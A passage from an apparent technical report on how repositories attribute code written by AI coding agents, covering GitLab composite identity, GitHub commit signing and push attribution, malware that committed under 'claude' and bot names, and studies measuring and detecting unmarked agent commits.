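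Permissions were the original reason for this design. An agent that serves a whole company may have access to projects that some employees can't see, and one of those employees could ask it to fetch something from such a project. GitLab therefore checks both identities and refuses the request if either lacks access (GitLab, 2025). This also helps with attribution, because GitLab can identify both parties when the agent acts, without relying on the agent to write the person's name in a message.

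On GitLab, the service account creates the commits, but GitLab attributes the merge request to the human who prompted the agent. It does this because a common compliance rule bars anyone from both writing a change and approving it for release. If the bot counted as the author, the person who asked for a change could also approve it. For this purpose, GitLab treats prompting an AI system as equivalent to writing the code. The rule is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a researcher who counted merge requests by author would attribute all of this work to people.

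In earlier documentation for its Amazon Q integration, GitLab called the service account the primary author and the human the secondary author. The current documentation reverses these labels, although the mechanism is the same. In both versions, the service account owns the token, and the token contains the human's ID. The label "primary author" therefore reflects GitLab's policy, and readers can't use it to determine who wrote the code.

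Composite identity doesn't cover Duo's chat in the website or code editor, and scheduled jobs run with tokens that don't identify a human. For these jobs, a beta GitLab feature that labels agent-created comments and work items shows "triggered by a schedule" where a username would otherwise go. This is better than naming whoever set up the schedule, perhaps a year earlier, as if they had just asked for the change.

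GitLab also keeps session records for a much shorter time than Copilot does. According to GitLab's *Sessions*, people need at least the Developer role to view a project's sessions, and GitLab deletes each session 30 days after its last activity. If a bug surfaces two months after a merge, the session that caused it will usually be gone. Audit events may remain, but those that record an agent's requests cover only one of GitLab's programming interfaces and omit Git operations such as cloning a repository. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a fuller record of each session. This feature is still in beta, and the record exists only if an administrator turned on storage before the session.

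### What a separate account leaves out

An account name such as "Claude" or "Copilot" does not identify a model. In April 2026, GitHub offered four models for the Claude agent and three for Codex (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* also describes an "Auto" option, which lets GitHub pick the model. If a user chooses it, even they may not remember which model did the work.

The account doesn't record later human edits either. If Maya amends Copilot's commit instead of adding her own, Git keeps Copilot as the author and changes only the committer. Her 5 lines are then credited to Copilot, and the message still links to a session log that doesn't contain them. The usual error is the opposite, crediting an agent's work to a person.

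Even with the log open, it can be hard to identify the prompt and who wrote it. GitHub's *Application card* explains that Copilot can receive a task through an issue, a pull request comment, a chat or an outside service such as Slack or Jira, and that GitHub adds other context before sending the task to the model. Suppose a stranger reports the date bug in an issue and suggests a fix, and Maya assigns the issue to Copilot. The commit names Maya as co-author, but the stranger wrote nearly all of the instruction.

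Users can also redirect a session while it runs. Copilot acts on the new message after it finishes its current step, and GitHub mentions that one user can prompt it to work on another user's session. If Maya starts the task and Tom later tells the agent to handle four-digit years as well, the co-author line names Maya. The log would show Tom's message and what the agent did next, so a reader could make a good guess about which instruction led to a given line. But the order of events doesn't prove it, because the agent had Maya's request, Tom's message and the repository's standing instructions in its context at the same time.

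### Proposals for delegated authority

Attribution can also be incomplete when one agent starts another, which is increasingly common. Maya might ask a planning agent to fix the bug, and the planner might have a second agent write the code. Copilot's co-author line and GitLab's composite token can each identify only one agent and one person.

One proposed remedy builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. An OAuth token can contain an `act` claim, short for "actor", which names the program that is using somebody else's authority. These claims can be nested:

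```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here the coding agent is acting for Maya on work that the planning agent passed to it. Otsuka and colleagues argue that each step in such a chain should narrow the permissions, so that the coding agent can't do anything Maya didn't allow. They find that OAuth handles a single step well, but that nobody has deployed a standard way to verify a longer chain.

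A repository's readers could learn more from this only if the code host checked the chain when it received a push and stored it next to the commit's hash. The push record could then identify both agents and Maya, regardless of the commit message. It would still record the permission granted, but not the wording of Maya's request. A token that allowed the planning agent to change the date parser would look the same whether Maya had asked for this fix or a different one.

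## Signed commits and authenticated pushes

Anyone can type any name into a commit, but signatures and push records are harder to fake. A signature shows that whoever made the commit could use a particular cryptographic key. A push record shows which account the code host authenticated when the commit arrived. Both help against impostors, but they reveal much less about whether an agent made the change, because an agent often uses its developer's key and account.

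### What a signature covers

A signing key has two halves. The owner keeps the private half secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone with the public half can check. When Maya runs `git commit -S`, Git first assembles the commit as usual, with its tree, parent, author, committer and message. It passes those bytes to a signing program, which returns a signature made with her private key. Git stores the signature in the commit as an extra field, `gpgsig`, and then computes the commit's hash. With the hashes and signature shortened, the agent's commit from Maya's machine would look like this:

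```
tree 7be0c4...
parent a41f92...
author Maya <maya@example.com> 1780000000 +0200
committer Maya <maya@example.com> 1780000000 +0200
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lHAAAA...
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix parsing of two-digit years

Dates such as 03/04/26 came out a century early.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent 2.1
```

To check the signature, Git removes the `gpgsig` field, which restores the original bytes, and uses the public key to check the signature against them. Those bytes include the tree's hash, which depends on every file, and the parent's hash, which depends on all the earlier history. They also include the message, so deleting the `Assisted-by` line invalidates the signature. Someone could still make a new commit without the line and sign it with a different key or leave it unsigned.

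The signature doesn't cover anything outside the commit, such as the branch name, Tom's approval or the account that pushed. Whoever creates the commit signs it, and that person may not be the author. If Maya applies a patch that a colleague emailed to her, she signs a commit that names the colleague as its author, but the colleague doesn't sign anything. Holtgrave and colleagues proposed adding a separate author signature to Git to address this.

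### What "Verified" means on GitHub

A valid signature only identifies a key, so Maya uploads her public key to her GitHub account to connect it to her name. When a signed commit arrives, GitHub looks for the matching key and checks that the committer's email address belongs to the same account. If it does, GitHub shows a green "Verified" label beside the commit. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit whose signature fails the check is labeled "Unverified", while an unsigned commit gets no label, so the unsigned commit is easier to overlook.

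These checks don't cover the author field. Tom could make a commit with Maya as author and himself as committer, sign it with his own key, and get a Verified label next to her name. Maya can guard against this by turning on vigilant mode. GitHub then marks Tom's commit "Partially verified", because his signature doesn't show that she agreed to it, and marks any unsigned commit in her name "Unverified".

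A commit also keeps its Verified label after its signing key is revoked. Since the change announced in GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024), GitHub has checked a signature when the commit first arrives and kept the result. If a thief copies Maya's key on Monday and pushes a signed commit on Tuesday, that commit stays Verified even after she revokes the key on Wednesday. But if revoking a key removed the label, every developer who replaced a key or left a company would lose it on years of honest work. GitHub also records the time of the check, which the person committing can't set. An investigator who knows when the theft happened can use that time to find the commits that GitHub verified afterwards.

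Holtgrave and colleagues found that developers rarely signed commits, and about 10% of commits could not be verified because there was no known signing key. ramimac.me lists having no key set up and co-authoring with an AI tool among the normal reasons for a commit to be unsigned. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of anything in most projects, though it means more when the developer otherwise always signs.

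### Long-lived keys, short-lived keys and GitHub's own key

GitHub recommends GPG or SSH keys for most individuals. A GPG key can have an expiry date, and its owner can revoke it. An SSH key is simpler to create, and many developers already have one for logging in to the code host. GitHub lets them also register that key for signing, but the signature and the push record then depend on a single secret. A program that can use Maya's key can both push and sign as her.

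Larger organisations sometimes use S/MIME and issue each employee a certificate. GitHub checks the certificate against a standard list of trusted issuers, so the employee doesn't have to upload a key.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. When Maya signs a commit with gitsign, its tool for Git, she logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and gitsign creates a new key pair for the commit. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to her email address. Gitsign then signs the commit, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. Anyone checking the commit a year later can use the log to confirm that it was signed within those ten minutes.

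A thief who searches Maya's disk the next day finds no signing key. But malware that is running while a login is active can request a certificate for itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) describes malware that had code to do this and sign package builds. When an automated job uses Sigstore, the certificate can identify the job instead of a person. This would be a good way to separate a cloud agent's commits from Maya's, but an agent that shares her login on her laptop would get a certificate in her name. GitHub doesn't accept Sigstore's certificates for commits, so it labels these signatures "Unverified" even when Sigstore's own tool confirms them.

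GitHub signs some commits itself. If Maya edits a file in the browser or presses the merge button, GitHub creates the commit on its servers. It has no access to her private key, so it signs with its own. The commit gets the same green "Verified" label, but here the label means that GitHub accepted a request from her logged-in session. Holtgrave and colleagues urged GitHub to make its own signatures look different from those of developers.

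Merging can also replace or remove signatures. A merge commit leaves Maya's and the agent's original commits and signatures unchanged. A squash merge produces one new commit signed by GitHub, so the main branch no longer shows any distinction between the agent's key and Maya's. A rebase merge copies the commits without valid signatures. GitHub says it can't sign the copies as its own because it didn't truly create them, and it can't sign for the committer either.

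The code host has to check the author's name correctly before it signs a commit, and GitHub once failed to. iter.ca describes a past flaw in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment, which was supposed to sign a commit only if the author was the logged-in user. A malformed commit could contain two author lines. GitHub's check read the second line, but Git used the first, so a user could get a valid GitHub signature on a commit under somebody else's name.

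### Signatures on agents' commits

Many organisations accept only signed commits on important branches. Until April 2026 this rule blocked Copilot's cloud agent, which could not sign its commits, so administrators had to exclude the agent or relax the rule. The agent now signs every commit, and GitHub says the Verified label gives users confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it.

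That is a reasonable claim about where the commit came from, but it doesn't establish who wrote the code. If Maya pastes 40 finished lines into the task and tells Copilot to commit them, Copilot's signature is just as valid as if the model had written them. The session log linked in the commit message could help show who wrote them, and the signature protects that link from later alteration because it covers the whole message.

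Other agents that work through a GitHub App can also get a GitHub signature, but GitHub marks a bot's commit as Verified only if the request comes from the authenticated bot and doesn't supply its own author, committer or signature. An agent that asks GitHub to put Maya's name in the author field therefore loses the automatic signature. An agent that makes commits with ordinary Git commands on a rented machine needs its own signing key.

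Attribution is worse on Maya's laptop. Developers who sign regularly usually set `commit.gpgsign`, which makes Git sign every commit automatically. Software on the laptop often keeps the key unlocked for hours so that they don't have to keep typing a passphrase. When the agent runs `git commit`, Git uses the same setting and the same unlocked key, and GitHub gives the commit the same label as Maya's own work. The signing system has worked correctly, because the commit was signed with Maya's key and she gave the agent access to it.

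If Maya's hardware key required a touch for each signature, she would at least know about every signing request, and an unexpected one during lunch would be suspicious. But after the twentieth request of the day, she might touch the key without reading the change, and the signature would be the same as if she had read it.

Maya could instead give the agent a separate signing key and register it to her account. GitHub would label both kinds of commit "Verified", but the keys have different fingerprints (short codes computed from the public keys), so an auditor with a list of fingerprints could separate the agent's commits from hers. This works only if the agent can't use her key and she doesn't use the agent's. Even then, her 5 corrected lines would be in a commit signed with the agent's key if she edited the file before the agent committed it.

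### GitHub's record of who pushed

*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) describes signing as the only defence GitHub offered against forged names in commits. GitHub already authenticated every push, but its pages showed the commit's author and committer rather than the account that pushed it. Holtgrave and colleagues had asked GitHub to display the pusher as well.

According to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), on 12 October 2026 GitHub began permanently storing the authenticated pusher of each commit and showing that account beside the author and committer, on its website and through its API. The preview is open only to customers on GitHub's enterprise plan, who have to request access through their account team, so most open-source projects can't use it yet.

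The preview also includes a rule, "Committer must match pusher", that administrators can turn on. It rejects a push if the committer's email address isn't one of the pusher's verified addresses, but it doesn't check the author. For example, suppose an attacker steals the login of Sam, a junior colleague, and wants a commit to look like Maya's. The last three rows show what happens with Maya's own login.

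| What happened | Author | Committer | Pusher | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with Sam's login names Maya twice | Maya | Maya | Sam | Rejected |
| Attacker with Sam's login forges only the author | Maya | Sam | Sam | Accepted |
| Attacker steals Maya's login | Maya | Maya | Maya | Accepted |
| Maya's agent uses her settings and login | Maya | Maya | Maya | Accepted |
| Maya's agent names itself twice but uses her login | ExampleAgent | ExampleAgent | Maya | Rejected |

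In the second row, the forged author gets past the rule, but a reader can see that Sam pushed the commit. Sam might have a good explanation, because applying a colleague's patch produces the same three names, but the mismatch is a reason to ask Maya whether she wrote it. In the third row, all three names agree but are misleading. If Maya always signs and the thief has her login but not her signing key, the missing signature is the only clue in the commit.

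The last two rows show an awkward side effect of the rule, which accepts an agent's commit made under Maya's name but rejects one that names the agent as committer. A team using the rule would need to put the agent's name in the author field or a trailer and leave Maya as committer, or give the agent its own account. The rule would also reject a push in which Maya uploads a colleague's unchanged commits for the first time. Since author, committer and pusher often differ for ordinary reasons, many projects would have to change how they work before turning the rule on.

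The pusher is still the best of the three fields for identifying whose account acted, because the person pushing can't simply type it in. But like any login record, it can't distinguish Maya from an agent using her credentials.

### Malware that posed as Claude and other bots

An agent marker, meaning any explicit sign in a repository that an agent took part, can be false as well as missing. In 2026, several strains of self-spreading malware stole developers' credentials and pushed malicious commits to the developers' projects under the names of familiar bots. Such a disguise can work because reviewers see so many routine commits from automated tools that they may only skim them.

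IronWorm, the malware that JFrog found committing as "claude", left 57 back-dated commits across nine organisations. JFrog didn't report whether they were signed, but GitHub's automation history showed that a human developer's account had pushed them. The malware could also pose as Dependabot and other maintenance bots when it changed a project's automation, although JFrog never saw it do so. TeamPCP, the group behind a related malware family called Shai-Hulud, published that family's source code in May. Datadog Security Labs found that the code also attributed commits to a "claude" address, so anybody who reused it would get the same false attribution.

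The largest count of signatures is in deepspecter's *Riding the Sandworm*, which covers 1,311 commits by a malware strain called Miasma. Of these, 93% were unsigned and 75% had false dates, typically almost three years too old. In 58%, the listed author didn't match the account that pushed the commit. In the other 42%, the names matched because the malware used the stolen account's own identity, so a search for mismatches would have missed them.

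*The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026), an account by one of Miasma's victims, describes malicious commits that reached five repositories within 49 seconds, all under the name of `github-actions`, the bot for GitHub's automation system. GitHub's programming interface reported the first commit as unsigned. GitHub signs the real bot's commits when they go through its own interface, so Florescu concluded that somebody had used a stolen credential to push from an ordinary Git client and had typed in the bot's name. However, a reader would not have noticed the missing label, because Florescu's own local commits were unsigned too.

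In August, a worm called ChainDrop got the Verified label on its commits. It spread through hundreds of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, after an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account. *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) lists five commits within four seconds under the name `github-actions[bot]`, all with GitHub's signature. They added files that could start the malware when a developer opened the project. More signed commits from the bot followed later that morning.

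The commits that put the malicious code into the packages themselves were unsigned. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that they used the maintainer's name. The maintainer's previous 29 commits had all been signed, according to SafeDep findings relayed in *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (WorkOS, 2026), so a missing signature was a warning sign in that project. The green labels were misleading. A rule requiring signatures would have stopped the unsigned commits unless the attacker had permission to turn it off, but it would have let the bot's commits through.

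According to Snyk, the label proves that GitHub signed the commit, not that the maintainer authorised the change. The reports differ on how the attacker obtained the signature. WorkOS says that GitHub signs commits made through its interface while letting the caller enter any author name, but GitHub's documentation says that bot commits with a custom author are not signed automatically. Datadog also found public event records that list the bot itself as the pusher. The attacker therefore probably used a genuine token belonging to the bot. If so, the author name was not forged, and the bot's account acted on the attacker's instructions.

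It is less certain that any commit with "claude" as its author was Verified. Aguirre (2026), in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, says they were, but bases this on text inside the malware and on how GitHub signs commits made through its interface. The signed commits in Datadog's timeline list the automation bot as author. WorkOS reports that the worm's commits carried a false `Co-authored-by: claude` trailer, which a signature would cover even though it is false.

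Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) recommends searching for the author name "claude" together with the worm's standard commit message. Searching for the name alone would also turn up legitimate commits from people who let Claude commit for them. Taking the name at face value could be a worse mistake, because a team might spend hours looking for a faulty agent session while the thief still had the developer's credentials.

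Push attribution would have helped with IronWorm, since the developer's account would have appeared beside "claude" and pointed to the stolen login. With ChainDrop's signed commits, push attribution would probably have shown the automation bot as both author and pusher. An investigator would then have had to find the automated job that held the bot's token and work out who had started it.

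## How much agent work carries a marker

Researchers estimate how much agents contribute to public software by searching repositories for agent markers. The accuracy of such a count depends on its precision, the share of marked commits that really involved an agent, and its completeness, the share of agents' commits that have a marker. Researchers can check precision by reading a sample of the marked commits. Completeness is much harder to measure, because an unmarked commit by an agent can look just like a person's. The best evidence on completeness comes from a few projects where people already knew, or had recorded separately, how the code was written.

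### Counting by names and phrases

| Search method | Example of a match | What it misses | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account list | Anthropic's address in the author field | Agents that commit under a developer's name | Forged names |
| Trailer search | `Co-authored-by: Copilot` | Trailers that a setting or a merge removed | People who share an agent's name |
| Message signature | "Generated with Claude Code" | Wording the search doesn't cover | People's commits that mention the product |
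| Author-name suffix | `Maya (aider)` | Developers who leave out the suffix | People with similar names |

An account list usually matches the name or email address in the commit, not the account that the code host authenticated. Researchers also look for files that configure or instruct an agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`. These files show that somebody prepared a repository for an agent, but not whether the agent made any commits, or which ones.

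Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several of these methods in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census of more than 180 million repositories. In a snapshot from October 2025, they found 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address in the author field. When they also searched commit messages, including trailers, the total for Claude Code rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Most of the gap arises because Claude Code usually leaves the developer as author and names Claude in a trailer. Even the larger number is a minimum, because none of the methods can detect a commit without a marker.

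The results also depend heavily on the exact search terms. A search for "Generated by Replit" matched four commits in the October snapshot, but adding the trailer that Replit, an online coding service, normally used raised the count to 312,705. The census lists no commits by Cursor's agent in that snapshot, probably because of its search terms, since Robbes and colleagues found about 40,700 matches for the agent's email address on GitHub the same month.

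A count of pull requests gives a very different ranking. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census of commits with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. AIDev has 814,522 pull requests by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, but the census found only 843 commits by Codex. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to squash merges erasing Codex's name. Squash merges probably don't explain the whole gap, because GitHub's squash merges credit every commit author as a co-author. Codex may often have committed under the user's name.

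In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched a smaller set of commits where mistakes matter more, those cited in GitHub's security advisories. These commits are usually the fixes for the vulnerabilities described. After removing false matches, they found 469 advisories with some sign of an agent. In 448 of these, a cited commit credited an agent directly. In the other 21, the commit only added an agent's instruction or configuration files.

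Here too, the evidence was almost always in the commit message, as it was for 447 of the 448 advisories. Only four had an agent's name in the author or committer field, so a search by account name alone would have found very few. The share of all reviewed advisories with some sign of an agent rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. Agents probably took part in more fixes, but developers may also have marked more of the agents' work. Both percentages count every advisory that cites no commit as having no agent.

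### How often a marker is right

Khosravani and Mockus checked their methods against 495 hand-labelled examples. The precision of each commit search was as follows:

| Search method | October 2025 snapshot | April 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Account list | 100% | 100% |
| Message text, including trailers | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The samples were small, so the differences between the snapshots may be partly chance. For the author-name method, the researchers labelled only 38 commits from each snapshot. In one test of author names containing "Claude", none of the eight sampled commits from October came from the agent, and four of the eight from April did. Some of the false matches were people named Claude.

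The security study had the same problem with Devin. Two of its researchers checked all 498 advisories that their search had linked to agents and rejected 29, a precision of about 94%. Each rejected advisory cited a commit co-authored by one of two human contributors with the first name Devin, and one of them accounted for 28 of the errors. A single prolific contributor can therefore distort a count, especially in a study of one project.

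Hora and Robbes (2026) got a better result in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* They searched author names and co-author trailers for agents' names, ignoring capitalisation, and found 48,563 agent commits among more than 1.2 million. They checked a random sample of 500 matches by hand and confirmed every one, so the true error rate among the matches is probably below about 0.6%.

One likely reason for the difference is that Hora and Robbes searched only repositories that already contained files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. A commit by "Claude" in such a repository is more likely to come from the agent than one in a repository picked at random. Their result is good evidence that markers in this kind of project are reliable, although a careful forgery could pass a visual check. It doesn't cover unmarked commits, because all 500 commits in the sample had markers.

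A correct match also shows only that an agent took part, not how much it wrote, so Khosravani and Mockus suggest reading the commits they matched by message as ones an agent "touched".

### Agent files without marked commits

A repository that is set up for an agent but has no marked commits is a rough sign of missing markers. Hora and Robbes found no marked commits in 949 of their 2,168 repositories, or 44%. In the census, 36.4% of the 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files in the April 2026 snapshot had no commit marked as Claude's. Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40% of projects with traces of agents had no marker on any commit.

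These figures agree quite well, but they don't show how much agent work is unmarked. Some of the projects may have added a configuration file and never used the agent. In others, developers may have let the agent edit files and then committed the changes themselves. Robbes and colleagues also saw instruction files with a rule that agents must never sign commits. A project with one marked commit and a thousand unmarked ones counts as marked in all three studies.

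### A project where agents made every commit

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which it is known how complete the markers are. MIP\* = RE is a major result in quantum complexity theory. The team had agents translate the proof of a theorem behind it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. People set goals, resolved discrepancies between the published proof and the Lean version, and checked the final statements. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and made every commit.

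The team then audited its own history up to 24 June 2026, looking for agents' names in the author field and in co-author trailers:

| Credit in the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent named as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| Person named as author, agent in a trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| Person named as author, no agent in a trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

Only 788 commits, or 28.4%, had either marker. The omissions seem unintentional. In the early months, the team ran the agents in terminals on its own computers, where they committed with the default Git settings, under the developers' names and without a trailer. The team later gave the agents their own names and set up trailers.

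In code review, agents also posted 782 replies to review comments through developers' GitHub accounts, so GitHub lists those replies as written by people.

Agents made every commit in this repository from the start, so every marked commit was an agent's and precision was perfect. But a researcher counting markers would have concluded that people made almost three quarters of the commits. The share of marked commits also rose as the team changed its settings, which would have looked like agents taking over more of the work.

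The claim that agents made every commit comes from the team itself. Its records of model use, which total about 30 billion tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), broadly support the claim, but they are totals and don't match each commit to a session. The audit may also have missed some markers because it didn't search for tags such as `[claude-review-fix]`, which agents that repaired pull requests put in the subject line.

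The 28.4% depends on when this team changed its settings. A team that had set up trailers on the first day might have marked nearly everything, so it would be a mistake to multiply other projects' counts by 3.5 to correct for missing markers.

### What logged sessions add

SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions, seems to offer a much larger test. The developers whose sessions it contains installed Entire, an open-source tool that records sessions and links them to commits. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the dataset's 205 repositories on 21 August 2026. Although every repository was included because somebody had used an agent there, 117 had no AI-authored commits. The median share of AI-authored commits was 0%, and the highest was 55.6%.

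Leith's figure covers each repository's whole lifetime, so the total includes years of commits from before coding agents existed. It therefore doesn't show that the agents' work was almost entirely unmarked. The caption also doesn't define "AI-authored". If the test was an agent's name in the author field, the count missed every commit that names Claude only as a co-author. If the test used Entire's records instead, the figure doesn't measure markers at all.

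*SWE-chat*, a paper by the dataset's creators (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), reports a very different average, with agents writing 55.3% of committed lines. It uses Entire's record of which lines came from the agent and covers a later release of the dataset with more than 700 repositories. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, while in 25.0% a person wrote all of it and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code.

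Both results can be true because they measure different things. Leith counted commits over each repository's lifetime and gave every repository equal weight. Baumann and colleagues counted lines committed in connection with recorded sessions, so repositories with many sessions count for more. The difference in weighting matters because a few repositories hold most of the sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a release that also had 205 repositories, with 5,851 sessions, a mean of about 29 per repository. Leith's median was 8, and 17.6% of the repositories had a single session. Many of the repositories at 0% could be ones where somebody tried an agent once or twice.

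To measure completeness with SWE-chat, researchers would have to take the commits that Entire links to an agent's lines and count how many also have a trailer or an agent's name. Neither the 0% nor the 55.3% figure comes from such a count. The result would still apply only to developers who chose to publish their sessions, who may be more open about using agents than most.

### Students who had to declare their agents

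Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a university course that made markers compulsory. Eighteen pairs of students had a week to build an application with coding agents. Every commit needed an `Agent:` trailer that named the tool, or said `none` if the code was handwritten. The students also had to save all their sessions in the repository, so the researchers could compare the trailers with the sessions.

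The researchers attributed 795 of the 1,051 commits (76%) to agents, but only 48% of those fell within two hours of a saved session. Three pairs had saved no sessions. The real overlap may be even smaller, since a commit made an hour after a session could come from different work. In this course, the session logs were less complete than the markers, so session logs are not always a reliable standard for judging trailers.

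Some trailers were missing too, even though they were part of a graded assignment. The students delivered 277 specifications (documents that describe what the code should do), and 83 of them were in commits that didn't declare who or what had written them. One pair of students committed four specifications without a trailer, but their saved prompts show that an agent had generated them from a one-paragraph description.

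The trailers may also have left out some of the students' own work. A student who edited an agent's code was supposed to add `+ manual` to the trailer. Eleven students never declared any handwritten or hand-edited code in their own commits, yet they typically credited themselves with about 20% of the final code. They may have overestimated their share or forgotten to declare their edits, and the repositories don't show which.

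The assignment required students to write specifications before the code. One pair asked an agent for specifications that appeared to date from the start of the project, then replaced the repository's history with one that included them. The original history had 39 commits and no specifications, while the new one had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Pinto and colleagues discovered the replacement through GitHub's activity log, but a researcher with only a copy of the finished repository would have measured the invented history.

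### What an unmarked commit shows

A missing tag revealed little in the kernel, where few contributors used it. More generally, the chance that an agent made an unmarked commit depends on how much of the project's work agents do and how much of that work they mark. Let *p* be the share of all commits that agents made and *c* the completeness of the markers, and assume that every marker is correct. Unmarked agent commits then make up *p*(1 − *c*) of the total, and all unmarked commits together make up 1 − *pc*. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that an agent made a given unmarked commit:

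*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

The table applies this formula to the 28.4% completeness of the MIP\* = RE project and to an invented project that marks 90% of its agents' commits.

| Share of commits made by agents | Chance at 28.4% completeness | Chance at 90% completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 9% |
| 90% | 87% | 47% |

At 28.4% completeness, a missing marker barely changes the estimate. At 90%, it is fairly good evidence of human work in a project where agents make half the commits, but not in one where they make nearly all of them. A reader can't determine which row or column applies from the markers alone, because a low count could mean that agents did little work or that much of their work went unmarked.

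If every agent in a project runs in a harness that adds a trailer automatically, and the team's merges preserve it, an unmarked commit probably didn't come from one of those agents, though it could still contain code that a developer copied from an agent elsewhere. If the team's practices are unknown, an unmarked commit shows only that its final author field and message don't name an agent. It doesn't show that a person wrote the code or that anybody hid an agent's part in it. Some researchers therefore look for signs of agents in the content of commits instead.

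## Detecting unmarked agent commits from their content

Even without a marker, an agent's commit differs on average from a person's in its message, size and code. Researchers have trained programs called detectors to recognise these differences. They need changes of known origin to train and test a detector, so they take changes with markers, delete the markers, and check whether the detector can identify the origin from what remains.

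In Maya's first commit, researchers would delete the `Assisted-by` line and withhold the author's name. The detector would get the subject line, the sentence below it, the 40 lines of code, and simple facts such as the number of files changed. Deleting mentions of the agent is called masking, and it has to be thorough because an agent's name can also appear in a session link, a template heading or the middle of a sentence.

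### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

A detector gives each commit a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Researchers use four measures to judge the results:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged commits that agents made |
| Recall | Share of agents' commits that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
| AUC | Chance that a random agent commit scores higher than a random human one |

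F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a detector sorts changes into several classes, such as one for each of five agents, each class has its own F1. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size, while macro F1 counts every class equally.

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of human commits wrongly flagged. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common agent commits are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warned that ROC plots can be deceptive when one class is much rarer than the other.

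### AgenTag and the five agents

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) presents a detector that identifies which agent created a pull request. The data came from the 932,791 agent pull requests collected in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Ghaleb kept those from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars and dropped a few incomplete records, leaving 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

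Ghaleb's masking first removed trailers and "Generated with" lines, then session links and template text, and finally any remaining mention of an agent's name. The last step also deleted unrelated uses of those names, such as "cursor" in the database sense.

AgenTag converts a pull request's description, commit messages and added code into lists of numbers, so that similar passages get similar numbers. It adds 41 measurements, such as the number of commits and the length of the description. A neural network learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together, and AgenTag assigns a new pull request to the agent whose pull requests have the nearest average position.

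AgenTag's weighted F1 was 0.957. Codex had made 65% of the pull requests, but answering "Codex" every time would have given a weighted F1 of only about 0.51. Macro F1 was lower, at 0.840, because the rarer agents were harder to recognise. The F1 for individual agents was 0.98 for both Codex and Copilot, 0.90 for Devin, 0.78 for Cursor and 0.56 for Claude Code.

To compare sources of evidence, Ghaleb used a sample with more even numbers of each agent:

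| Evidence | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Added code | 0.589 |
| Titles, descriptions and commit messages | 0.890 |
| All text and the 41 measurements | 0.909 |
| All text, the measurements and the code | 0.907 |

Adding the code to the other evidence did not improve identification. Ghaleb suggests that agents all aim to write conventional code and differ more in how they describe it. The median commit message was 35 characters long for Codex and 231 for Claude Code, excluding its trailer. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". AgenTag read only the first 4,000 characters of added code, so a better method might find more useful signals. However, four ways of representing the code all scored 0.59 or less.

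It is easy to mistake an agent's trailer for its writing style. In an earlier study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb reached an F1 of 97.2% without masking trailers and described Codex's commit messages as long and multi-line. AgenTag showed that Codex's messages were short, and that the number of lines had helped to identify them because trailers lengthened other agents' messages. On average, 84% of the commit messages in a Devin pull request had several lines before masking, and 28% did afterwards.

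Restoring all the markers raised the weighted F1 of AgenTag's text-only version from 0.947 to 0.973. Scores for most agents rose little, but Claude Code's rose from 0.446 to 0.717. The dataset's labels for Claude Code's pull requests came from their trailer, so a detector that reads the trailer only repeats the label.

All of these scores apply only to changes made by an agent. Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could tell agents' pull requests from people's, using equal numbers of each, and it achieved an F1 of 0.89. The title and description alone gave 0.85, or 0.81 when Ghaleb tested on projects that were not in the training data and used only projects with both kinds of pull request.

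### Agent or human, one commit at a time

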